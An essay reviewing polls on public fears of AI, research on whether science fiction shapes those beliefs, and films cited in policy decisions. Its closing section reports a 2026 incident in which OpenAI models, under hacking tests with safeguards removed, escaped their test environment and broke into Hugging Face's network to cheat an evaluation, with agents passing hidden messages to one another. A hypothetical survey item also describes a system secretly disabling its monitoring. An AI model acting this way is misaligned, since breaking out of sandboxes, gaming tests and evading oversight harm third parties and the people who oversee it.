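Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the danger plausible. Or they may think of it unprompted but leave it out because they worry about looking silly, a worry that a pollster's list would remove. In either case, how much fear a poll finds depends partly on whether the pollster mentions AI first.

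### Jobs, fraud and loss of control

When people describe their fears about AI in their own words, they write most often about work. Moreira and colleagues asked 330 participants to write what they feared and hoped for. Participants mentioned lost jobs 144 times, irresponsible use (including crime and surveillance) 66 times, and misinformation such as faked videos 55 times. Uncontrollable AI and conscious AI were not among the five most common themes, but 15 of the most fearful white participants mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable, and 10 political independents with more typical views mentioned AI gaining consciousness.

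Even when people fear losing control of an AI, we learn little about what they think it would want, because something can be uncontrollable without intending harm, like a lorry whose brakes have failed.

Fear for jobs was also widespread in the American polls of 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. CBS News (2026) and YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults in May, and most expected the same. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey from 22 to 28 June, reports that worry about job losses is rising.

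Pew also asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Concern has grown over the years. The question is useful for tracking the public mood but not the reasons for it, since a translator who is losing clients and a man who expects Skynet would both choose "more concerned than excited".

Opinion is less gloomy across a larger set of countries. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They sorted people into eleven groups by values and social position. In each group, between 49 and 62 per cent took a favourable view, and optimism about science and technology in general best predicted such a view.

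Some distrust of AI is distrust of the people who run it. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Someone could give the most distrustful answer and still believe that AI wants nothing.

Fewer Americans fear human extinction than worry about privacy or misinformation. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84 per cent of Americans were concerned about its effects on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effects on personal privacy, but only 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The extinction question did not specify which technology.

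People also think criminals are more likely to misuse AI than AI is to escape human control. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how risky. Misuse by criminals averaged 68 for likelihood and AI that humans could no longer control averaged 18, on a scale where negative scores meant unlikely. The risk scores were much closer, at 68 and 57, so these people seem to have thought that losing control would be nearly as dangerous as criminal misuse.

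Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, report on a narrower survey, linked to the British Social Attitudes series, which asked about eight uses of AI. People saw the most benefit relative to concern in cancer scans and police facial recognition, and the least in driverless cars and mental health chatbots. Someone who is afraid of a driverless car probably fears that it will fail to detect a cyclist, not that it will want to hurt one.

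AI researchers have similar priorities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyses 3,718 answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, while a small fraction mentioned existential risk.

### Independence and feelings

Most people doubt that today's AI has feelings, but expect that some future AI may. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of a representative sample of 825 American adults. The survey defined subjective experience as seeing, hearing or feeling things, such as pleasure and pain, from one's own point of view. Some respondents estimated the chance that an AI would have it by certain dates, and the median answers were 5 per cent for 2024, 30 per cent for 2034 and 60 per cent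 for 2100.

The average for 2024 was 16 per cent, three times the median, so a minority must have been far more confident than the rest. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, also judges that public scepticism remains high but could weaken as AI becomes more human-like. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, reports that Americans already attributed more of a mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021, according to AIMS, the Sentience Institute survey that produced the 48 per cent figure for extinction.

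Many people think that feelings would make AI more dangerous. Dreksler and colleagues found that 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and only 14 per cent disagreed. They also surveyed 582 AI researchers. Among those shown the same statement, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. Neither group had a consensus on whether such systems would treat humanity more morally.

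The 59 per cent may expect an AI with feelings to hate them, or they may simply assume that such a machine would also do as it pleased. Pauketat and colleagues tested these two ideas separately in four experiments with 2,702 Americans, who read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion.

In the first experiment, half of the participants read that Corion acted independently. It turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The other half read that Corion could never turn itself on. In the second experiment, participants read either that Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze or that it felt nothing. Later experiments combined the descriptions, so that Corion could be independent, sentient, both or neither.

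People had trouble separating independence from the ability to feel. Reading that Corion was independent raised their rating of its ability to feel by about 30 points out of 100, although the description did not mention feelings. Reading that it had feelings raised their rating of its independence by about 37 points. In an earlier pilot study, people included free will among the abilities that make something sentient.

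In each of the first two experiments, the description also raised people's ratings of how harmful AI is by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Across all four experiments, independence increased the sense of threat more than feelings did, and the effect of feelings was inconsistent. This suggests that at least some of the 59 per cent are afraid of what a machine might do if nobody were in charge of it, whether or not it had feelings. The evidence is indirect, because Corion doesn't exist and the questions about harm concerned robots and AI in general.

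All the participants in the first two experiments also read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. Readers of *R.U.R.* would recognise this as the beginning of a grievance. But the questions about harm were about whether AI might hurt people, for example future generations, not whether Corion would want revenge.

### Whether an AI would mean harm

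Poll questions about malicious AI may refer to human malice. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* asked roughly 2,000 Americans each year, in 2021 and 2022, whether they were concerned about AI "being used for malicious intent". The words "being used" imply that the intent belongs to a person, such as a fraudster or a terrorist. Many people who agree that AI could be malicious in this sense may not mean to say anything about what AI wants.

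The AIMS survey comes closer to measuring what people believe about the machine's own motives. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) had people rate how far AI was friendly, sought power or had its own motivations. These ratings are useful but don't isolate malice. Colossus seeks power to prevent war, and Omohundro's chess robot would seek it to play better chess. Someone could call both power-seeking and unfriendly without thinking that either enjoys hurting people.

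Open-ended answers could reveal more if researchers sorted them by motive. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons Americans gave for disagreeing with a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 9 per cent of those who disagreed said that AI would stay under our control, and another 5 per cent said that it couldn't cause harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous.

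That last category combines beliefs about feelings, ability and independence, which need to be separated. It does show that a few people reject the danger because they think a machine would need a mind to be dangerous. The people who agreed with the statement also gave reasons, and some may have described what they thought an AI would want. Sorting those reasons by the motive they attribute to the AI would be an easy way to start.

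Direct questions about why an AI would harm people are hard to find. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. Someone with access to that database could check how rare such questions are. Until pollsters ask them more often, nobody can say how many people expect a machine that hates them, or how many of the 27 per cent of American voters who think extinction is likely are imagining something like AM.

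The same gap weakens the complaint that the public fears the wrong thing. Kelsey Piper may be right that people who picture robots with a deep loathing for humanity find AI risk ridiculous, but the polls can't show how many people picture AI that way. Studies that link people's viewing habits to their general attitudes to AI also can't show that films teach them to expect malice, unless the researchers measure that expectation separately.

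A better survey might ask respondents to imagine that an AI had killed many people, and to write down why it did so. It would then show them a list of reasons: someone ordered it to, it made a mistake, people were in the way of its goal, it was protecting itself, or it wanted people to suffer. The list would come second because it can prompt answers that respondents wouldn't have thought of themselves, as the difference between 9 and 17 per cent suggests. A last question could ask whether the AI would go on hurting people who were no threat to it and had nothing it could use, which only a malicious AI would do.

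## Whether fiction shapes what people believe about AI

A survey could show how many people expect machines to hate them, but not where they got the idea. Some may have taken it from *The Terminator*, while others may have gone to see the film because they already distrusted machines. To show that fiction is responsible, researchers need a plausible explanation of how a story could change a belief, and evidence that it has done so.

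### How a story might change a belief

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to recurring media portrayals shifts people's beliefs about the real world towards those portrayals. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out in 1976, when American television was full of violent crime. They found that heavy viewers gave higher estimates of their own chance of meeting violence than light viewers did. On this theory, a pattern repeated over hundreds of programmes gradually comes to seem normal, even if no single programme convinces anyone.

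The link between television and fear could instead reflect where people live. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald surveyed people in Toronto a few years later and found that those in high-crime neighbourhoods watched more television and were more afraid. Once they took the neighbourhood into account, the overall link between viewing and fear disappeared. In a 2021 analysis of five decades of cultivation research, the average correlation between viewing and beliefs was about 0.1, so viewing accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the differences between people's beliefs.

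A single story might also change a belief if it absorbs the reader completely. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had students read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The more absorbed the students were, the more they agreed afterwards with beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made little difference. But Green and Brock couldn't directly control how absorbed each student was, and students who already distrusted psychiatric patients may have been more easily absorbed.

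People also pick up false information from fiction. In a 2003 study, Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had students read short stories in which characters made claims about the world, some of them false. On a general knowledge test afterwards, the students gave wrong answers more often if they had read them in a story, and many believed they had known those answers all along. This is the most convincing of the three findings, because the researchers controlled which errors each student read.

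Evidence that readers pick up false facts from fiction is hard to apply to beliefs about a machine's motives. A reader who learns the wrong capital of a country from a novel has no reason to suspect that the novelist made it up, but everyone knows that Skynet is invented. Viewers might more easily absorb one of the plot's assumptions, such as the idea that a computer has to become self-aware before it can turn on anyone. But a reader absorbed in AM's story might also come away with a belief about motives, namely that any imprisoned mind would want revenge.

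### Asking people what influenced them

Many people say they learn about AI from fiction. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Films or television shows were a source for 40 per cent, slightly behind social media (45 per cent) and television reports (42 per cent). One American respondent asked whether nobody watched films, amazed that anyone could be hopeful about AI given how such stories end.

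People are less reliable at judging how much a source has influenced them. *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) asked 121 people whether science fiction had affected their views of AI. All but eight said it had, though only 16 chose "extremely". The researchers recruited the participants through science fiction forums, AI forums and their own contacts, and 41 had doctorates. Even a typical audience might misjudge its influences, like the students who denied that a number had affected their guess of how many doctors were in the phone book.

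Unprompted answers may be more informative. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 Americans in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Those who watched the most science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control. Watching it seems to have given them examples of AI without making them more fearful.

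Obozintsev concluded from open-ended answers in an earlier experiment that threatening computers and killer robots in entertainment provide a foundation for people's understanding of AI. That may be true, but someone can mention a film without having learned anything from it. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, describes 20 British focus groups that discussed genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often brought up science fiction, but as a joke, a criticism or a quick way to explain what they meant. Jenny Kitzinger, who worked on that study, later argued that blaming science fiction lets scientists dismiss public worries without answering them.

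### Killer robots and real weapons

In 2013 a group of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to kill. Critics accused it of using the language of films to frighten people. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested that accusation that May with a survey of 1,000 Americans, conducted by the polling company YouGov.

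In the survey reported in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013), half of the sample said how they felt about "completely autonomous robotic weapons" and the other half about "completely autonomous lethal robots". Respondents then said whether they would support a campaign for a treaty. Half of them read the campaign's real name, and the rest read about "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons".

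Overall, 55 per cent opposed the weapons and 26 per cent favoured them. The wording made almost no difference to either question. Carpenter concluded on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva that people fear killer robots because the machines are frightening, whatever anyone calls them. Carpenter also found no sign that the name had the opposite effect by making a serious subject sound like a comic book, as a reader had suggested it might.

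The test could have missed a modest effect. The margin of error was 3.6 points for the whole sample, or about seven points for a comparison between its two halves. Everyone had also just read that several countries were developing weapons that could choose targets and fire without a human in control. After that description, the word "robots" may have had little further effect.

Other information did change people's minds, so opposition to autonomous weapons was not completely fixed. Carpenter's colleague Michael Horowitz reported in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary.

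Carpenter and Kevin Young then asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first group had been reminded of the films when they gave their opinions. Carpenter and Young report in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, that this reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole.

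An effect did appear among the keenest science fiction fans, who were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. Pintér adds that people who had watched frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than people who had watched hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

Fans choose what they watch, so their opposition might have come from something else, such as a long-standing distrust of armies. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because Young and Carpenter assigned the order of the questions at random. It suggests that fans connect real weapons with films when prompted, but it doesn't show that the films formed their opinions. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

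Opposition to autonomous weapons is also weak evidence that people expect AI to be malicious. Such a weapon kills because an army built it to kill, and an opponent may only be afraid that it will mistake a farmer for a soldier. Films might still affect policy by influencing the people who campaign against these weapons. Carpenter explored this possibility in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* by interviewing campaigners.

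### Whether keen viewers think differently about AI

In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 Americans how often they watched science fiction and how they felt about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. They surveyed 1,205 of the same people again in September and early October. If science fiction was turning its viewers against AI, the people who watched the most should have become less supportive than everyone else. They were no less supportive in March, and they had not become so by the second survey.

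Science fiction seemed to matter only in combination with other habits. The researchers estimated support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who followed technology news almost every day, regular viewers of science fiction scored 2.89 and people who hardly watched it scored 2.30. But among regular viewers, those who often talked about technology with friends, relatives or colleagues scored 1.77, while those who rarely did scored 2.65.

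Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI at the time, made the friendly machines in films seem more plausible, and that conversations focused on the menacing ones. Nobody recorded the conversations, so this is a guess. The combinations of films with news, films with conversation, and news with conversation explained less than 1 per cent of the differences in people's attitudes.

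For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, and 228 of them said that AI could take over the world, a belief close to the plot of *The Terminator*. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to say so than people who did not.

Nader and colleagues found that 24 per cent of people who thought entertainment showed AI realistically believed in a takeover, compared with 19 per cent of those who found the portrayals unrealistic. They report this link as statistically significant. By a standard test on just these two groups, however, a gap that large would appear nearly one time in five if there were no real difference. The test Nader and colleagues used may also have included people who were undecided about realism.

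Even if the gap is real, films that seem realistic may lead people to expect a takeover, or people who already expect one may find the films realistic. People who found the portrayals realistic were also more hopeful. Of those who took a side, 83 per cent were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64 per cent of those who found the portrayals unrealistic. This would be odd if the main lesson they had drawn from films was that machines are hostile.

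Audiences may not see the machines as hostile. Only 35 per cent of people in the survey called the portrayal of AI in the *Terminator* series negative. Another 16 per cent called it positive, perhaps because they remembered the Terminator that protects a boy. When asked what images of AI came to mind, more people chose helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527).

Nader and colleagues also held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from *Terminator 2* and other films. Only one participant thought a doomsday like the one in *The Terminator* was realistic, and even this person expected the details to be nothing like the films. The participant imagined a machine, brilliant in one way and stupid in another, that burned the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. People at a university may know more about AI than most, but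 the remark shows that someone can watch a film about a malicious AI and still expect a real one to cause harm without malice.

The strongest evidence for a link between viewing and fear comes from a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee. According to Pintér, people who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after the researchers accounted for age and other personal characteristics. This doesn't contradict Brewer and colleagues, because someone can be afraid of AI and still want the government to fund research on it. But Liang and Lee measured fear and viewing at the same time, so they can't say which came first. They also can't tell from a fear score whether someone expects a robot to hate them or to take their job.

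Research on cultivation has since turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how exposure to AI in news and entertainment is associated with people's estimates of AGI's development. It distinguishes cognitive from emotional effects. This distinction is useful because a film could make someone uneasy about AI without changing their view of how soon AGI will arrive.

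Another problem with all comparisons between keen viewers and other people is that few people have avoided these films. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of Americans had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If almost everyone has absorbed the same picture of AI from films, keen and occasional viewers may give the same answers even though films shaped the views of both groups. The surveys therefore count against the idea that watching more makes people more afraid, but they can't rule out that films have influenced society as a whole.

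Comparing countries might help show whether fiction shapes what people believe about AI. When Kelley and colleagues asked what feelings AI brought to mind, about 30 per cent of people in Australia, Canada, the United States and France expressed worry, compared with 14 per cent in South Korea, 11 per cent in Nigeria and 9 per cent in India. Western films could explain the difference, but these countries also differ in wealth, age and experience of technology, and Hollywood films reach all of them.

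### Experiments with pictures, robots and headlines

Experiments avoid the problem of self-selected viewers because researchers decide who sees what. James Bingaman and colleagues ran one in 2021 using pictures of AI from films and elsewhere. According to Brewer and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the experiment, participants read a text presenting AI either as progress or as a source of uncontrollable danger, and saw either friendly robots or menacing machines such as Skynet and Ultron. Support for AI was lowest among those who got the alarming text with the menacing pictures, and highest among those who got the hopeful text with the friendly ones.

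Images from films can therefore strengthen a message, at least for a few minutes. But viewers can't tell from a still picture of Ultron why it wants to destroy humanity, so the experiment can't show what people learn from its motive.

Showing people whole films can't establish whether the films change their beliefs without a proper comparison. Pintér describes a study in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction and read an article about humans and robots. Nearly half then considered a technological takeover realistic. The researchers apparently didn't measure what the students thought beforehand, so the films could have raised that figure, lowered it or left it unchanged.

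Fiction can also make people more comfortable with robots. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues surveyed 379 older Americans in 2016 and found that those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. Martina Mara and Markus Appel had people read a science fiction story before they met Telenoid, a pale, limbless robot with a human face. The readers found it less eerie than did people who had read a leaflet or nothing. These results are about machines that might help around the house or hold a conversation, and someone could welcome such a robot while still fearing a military computer.

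Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues combined focus groups, an online survey and interviews with people who met a real robot. According to Pintér, they found that science fiction made people slower to accept the robot but also prepared them for the idea that robots would one day be part of society. When people met the robot, their hopes and fears moved closer to what it could do. If a short meeting can change expectations this way, people may not hold beliefs taken from films very firmly.

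People can become more alarmed about AI without fiction. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* describes an experiment run soon after the launch of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. The researchers had 170 Americans read a short article about either such networks or human-centred uses of AI. Those who read about the networks saw AI as a greater threat to human existence, and most of the difference came from heavy AI users.

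The people who knew AI best reacted most, which counts against the idea that people fear AI because they know it only from films. But this result depends on one part of a small sample, so it may not hold up. The article about helpful AI may also have reassured its readers, in which case alarm would explain only part of the difference. And machines talking among themselves may have seemed sinister because the readers had seen something similar in a film.

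The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran much larger experiments on factual warnings. In three online studies, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe but didn't distract people from present problems such as bias and lost jobs, which still worried them more.

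This weakens the common complaint that thinking about killer robots leaves people with no attention for ordinary harms, since people can evidently worry about both. However, a headline is very different from a two-hour film, and a reader has more reason to believe the headline.

### The same plot with a different motive

None of these studies tested whether a story about a hateful machine makes people expect real machines to hate them. A direct test would need two versions of one story that differed only in the machine's motive. Showing one group *Colossus* and another an adaptation of Ellison's story would not be enough, because the two stories also differ in their deaths, their endings and how much torture they contain.

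Hatred and indifference have to lead to the same actions in the plot. Suppose a computer controls the water supply of a remote desert town. It locks the engineers out and turns off the taps, and forty people die before someone cuts its power. It might do this out of indifference, because its goal is to keep the reservoir full and people drink from it, or out of hatred, to watch them suffer.

The machine's speech would have to vary separately from its motive. That requires four versions, with the hateful machine and the indifferent one each shown both taunting people and staying silent. If only the hateful machine taunted people, nobody could tell whether the motive or the taunting had affected the audience.

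| | The machine speaks | The machine is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | It tells the town over a loudspeaker how much it enjoys their begging | An engineer finds records showing that it wanted them to suffer |
| Indifferent | It announces the water level and tells people to leave the valves alone | An engineer finds records showing that it only wanted a full reservoir |

The researchers would randomly assign people to the versions and give another group an unrelated story. A few weeks later, in what looked like a separate survey, they would ask everyone why a real AI might kill many people and whether it would stop once nobody stood in its way. The delay and the seemingly separate survey would make it harder for people to guess what the researchers wanted to hear.

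The survey could also test whether a belief in malice makes people look for the wrong warning signs. Respondents could read about a courteous system that secretly disables its own monitoring and a rude one that accepts every correction, then say which is more urgent to switch off. If those who had seen the hateful machine chose the rude system more often than the others did, that would be some evidence that such stories leave people badly prepared.

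Such an experiment would need a large sample. Suppose 20 per cent of people who saw the indifferent machine later said that a real AI would want people to suffer, compared with 25 per cent of those who saw the hateful one. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 1,090 people for each motive, or nearly 2,200 across the four versions. With 85 for each motive, roughly the size of the groups in the experiment on AI-only social media, they could reliably detect only a difference between 20 and about 40 per cent. Some people would also drop out before the second survey. If the researchers kept 62 per cent of their sample, as Brewer and colleagues did, they would need to start with about 3,500 people, not counting those who read the unrelated story.

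One short story would not be a fair test of cultivation, which is supposed to work through years of repetition. Researchers could give people a series of stories over several months, but even that would be little compared with a lifetime of films. Finding no effect would show only that more stories about hateful machines make little difference to people who have already seen many.

They should also ask people why the machine in the story turned off the water. Some people who saw the version with the indifferent machine might remember it as hating the town, just as some accounts of *The Terminator* describe a malice in Skynet that the film does not show. In that case, rewriting the villains of future films might do little to change what people expect, because audiences would still imagine hatred that wasn't in the story.

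## Fictional AI in news coverage and government decisions

Surveys of ordinary viewers would miss a film's effect on the few people who write laws and headlines. A film could have no effect on most of its audience and still matter if it changed a president's mind, or if editors kept using its villain to illustrate articles about AI. Journalists like telling stories of such influence and often exaggerate them.

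### Reagan and *WarGames*

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* collects the memories of people who made the film or saw it with him. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary, remembers that the room was silent at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. The president's doctor replied that he had himself worked a payphone with the ring pull from a drinks can, as the hero does in the film.

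The following Wednesday, Reagan described the plot to a room of cabinet members and congressmen. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could break into the country's most sensitive computers, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan in *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think".

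According to Kaplan, that exchange led, through a series of memos, working groups and studies, to National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The directive warned that foreign intelligence services were already breaking into computer and telephone systems on a large scale. It put the National Security Agency in charge of protecting such systems, a power that Congress later took away.

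Weinberg saw the screening and confirms that Reagan brought the film up with congressmen afterwards. The directive also survives, but how far the film caused it is harder to establish. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens with advances in microelectronics and the rapid growth of information services, which would have worried officials even without the film. The CIA's archive also holds a twelve-page directive with almost the same title, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), catalogued under September 1983. If that date is right, officials had a text within three months of the screening. They may have worked quickly because the president was interested, or started before he saw the film.

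Some experts already knew about the problem. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned the Defense Department about intruders for years before he advised the writers of *WarGames*. According to the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston, the department ignored Ware until it heard his warning from the president. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. That seems fair if it means the film brought a neglected warning to the president, who could demand an answer.

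Bankston adds that congressional committees watched clips from *WarGames* in 1984 while considering the first federal laws against hacking. There is less evidence for larger claims about the influence of films. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who partly inspired the hero of *WarGames*, credits the film with persuading both superpowers to take weapons systems offline and put more people in charge of them, but cites no document. Weinberg rejects the idea that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, because Reagan had formed his views on both long before.

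*WarGames* is probably the best case of a film about AI changing government policy, though not policy on AI. Reagan's question was more about the teenager in the film than the computer. The directive and the 1984 laws dealt with people breaking into computers, not with a computer that can't tell a game from a war.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. In the film, the Entity, a rogue program that returns in *The Final Reckoning*, sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw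 plenty more to worry about".

Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity, the AI villain in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, "helped inspire" Biden to sign his 2023 executive order on AI. The AV Club wrote in a headline that he started to take AI seriously after seeing the film. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, Drezner collected six such headlines and found that their articles added nothing about the order to what the Associated Press had already reported.

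The original report describes months of preparation. Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned technology executives and campaigners about it. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Drezner concludes that the film played a modest role at best, and suspects that the fakes influenced Biden more than the film did, and that the film had more effect on Reed.

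Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried before the film began. Reagan had asked a question that his staff had to answer, but nobody in the Associated Press account describes Biden asking for anything because of the Entity. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily have thought that the president took his AI policy from a Tom Cruise film, which would make the policy easier to laugh at.

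### Campaigners and killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had an awkward relationship with science fiction, according to Carpenter, who interviewed its leading figures and attended its main events. Carpenter writes in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that journalists had been mentioning *The Terminator* in reports on autonomous weapons since at least 2007, six years before the campaign existed. When a network of worried scientists asked disarmament groups for help, the groups turned them down, fearing that people would treat the subject as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood scares.

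In this case the films seem to have delayed the campaign. The delay supports people who avoid the Terminator comparison because they think busy organisations may dismiss anything that sounds silly. However, it shows only what the disarmament groups feared. Carpenter's survey with Young found little sign that the films had put most of the public off or won them over.

The groups eventually decided they couldn't escape the association and might as well use it. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, advised mentioning science fiction at the start to get it out of the way, then moving on to the real world. The campaign chose a friendly robot as its mascot and said in its first press release that it wasn't talking about the Terminator.

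At a United Nations meeting on the weapons in Geneva in May 2014, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* from the floor. The speakers who brought up films were trying to discredit the campaign. Nils Melzer, a security expert, opened a presentation with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons. The press made more use of the films. The *Wall Street Journal* used a still from *RoboCop* under a headline about Judgment Day, and Reuters chose a picture from *The Terminator*. Carpenter points out that editors normally pick the headlines and pictures, and that writers were often dismayed by the choices.

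Campaigners have an obvious reason to present themselves as sober, but Carpenter was in Geneva and didn't have to rely on their word. In a later article for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter acknowledge that activists use images from popular culture to press their case, so activists may have been more restrained in Geneva than elsewhere.

Carpenter found that science fiction serves a different purpose among people who already know the subject. *Friday Nerd Blegging* suggests that silly comparisons can calm a heated argument and give opponents a sense of belonging to the same group. A disarmament lawyer and an air force officer may disagree about who should be allowed to kill whom, but they can still laugh at the same joke about *Battlestar Galactica* without either of them expecting a robot uprising.

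Military officers have also referred to the films in serious discussions. According to an Associated Press article carried by WTOP, General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke in 2016 of "the Terminator conundrum". He meant the problem of machines that can make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules for them. Selva described machines without a conscience, but he didn't suggest that they would hate anyone.

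### "Skynet Day"

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not name the model, which the company had not yet identified. A reader commented that the incident was "literally the plot of terminator 2", and another corrected it to *Terminator 3*. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had broken in. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards removed, and they had got out of the test environment.

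Journalists described the same OpenAI incident in very different ways. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the models did so to cheat on an evaluation. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) made the incident sound more like a revolt, while *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026) made it sound more like an accident. A week later, a reporter for Fortune (2026) read a printed copy of Hugging Face's fuller report and called it a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel".

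The Associated Press article carried by WTOP went furthest. It described "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July, but named nobody who used the phrase, and said that Skynet now looked more like a forecast. It also cited HAL reading the astronauts' lips and the velociraptors of *Jurassic Park* learning to open a door. It later acknowledged that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", and it correctly gave Skynet's motive as self-preservation.

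OpenAI's models acted for a different reason. In their test, called ExploitGym, a model must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that some tasks may have no known solution. The company ran many copies of the models at once, as separate agents that were meant to work alone. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

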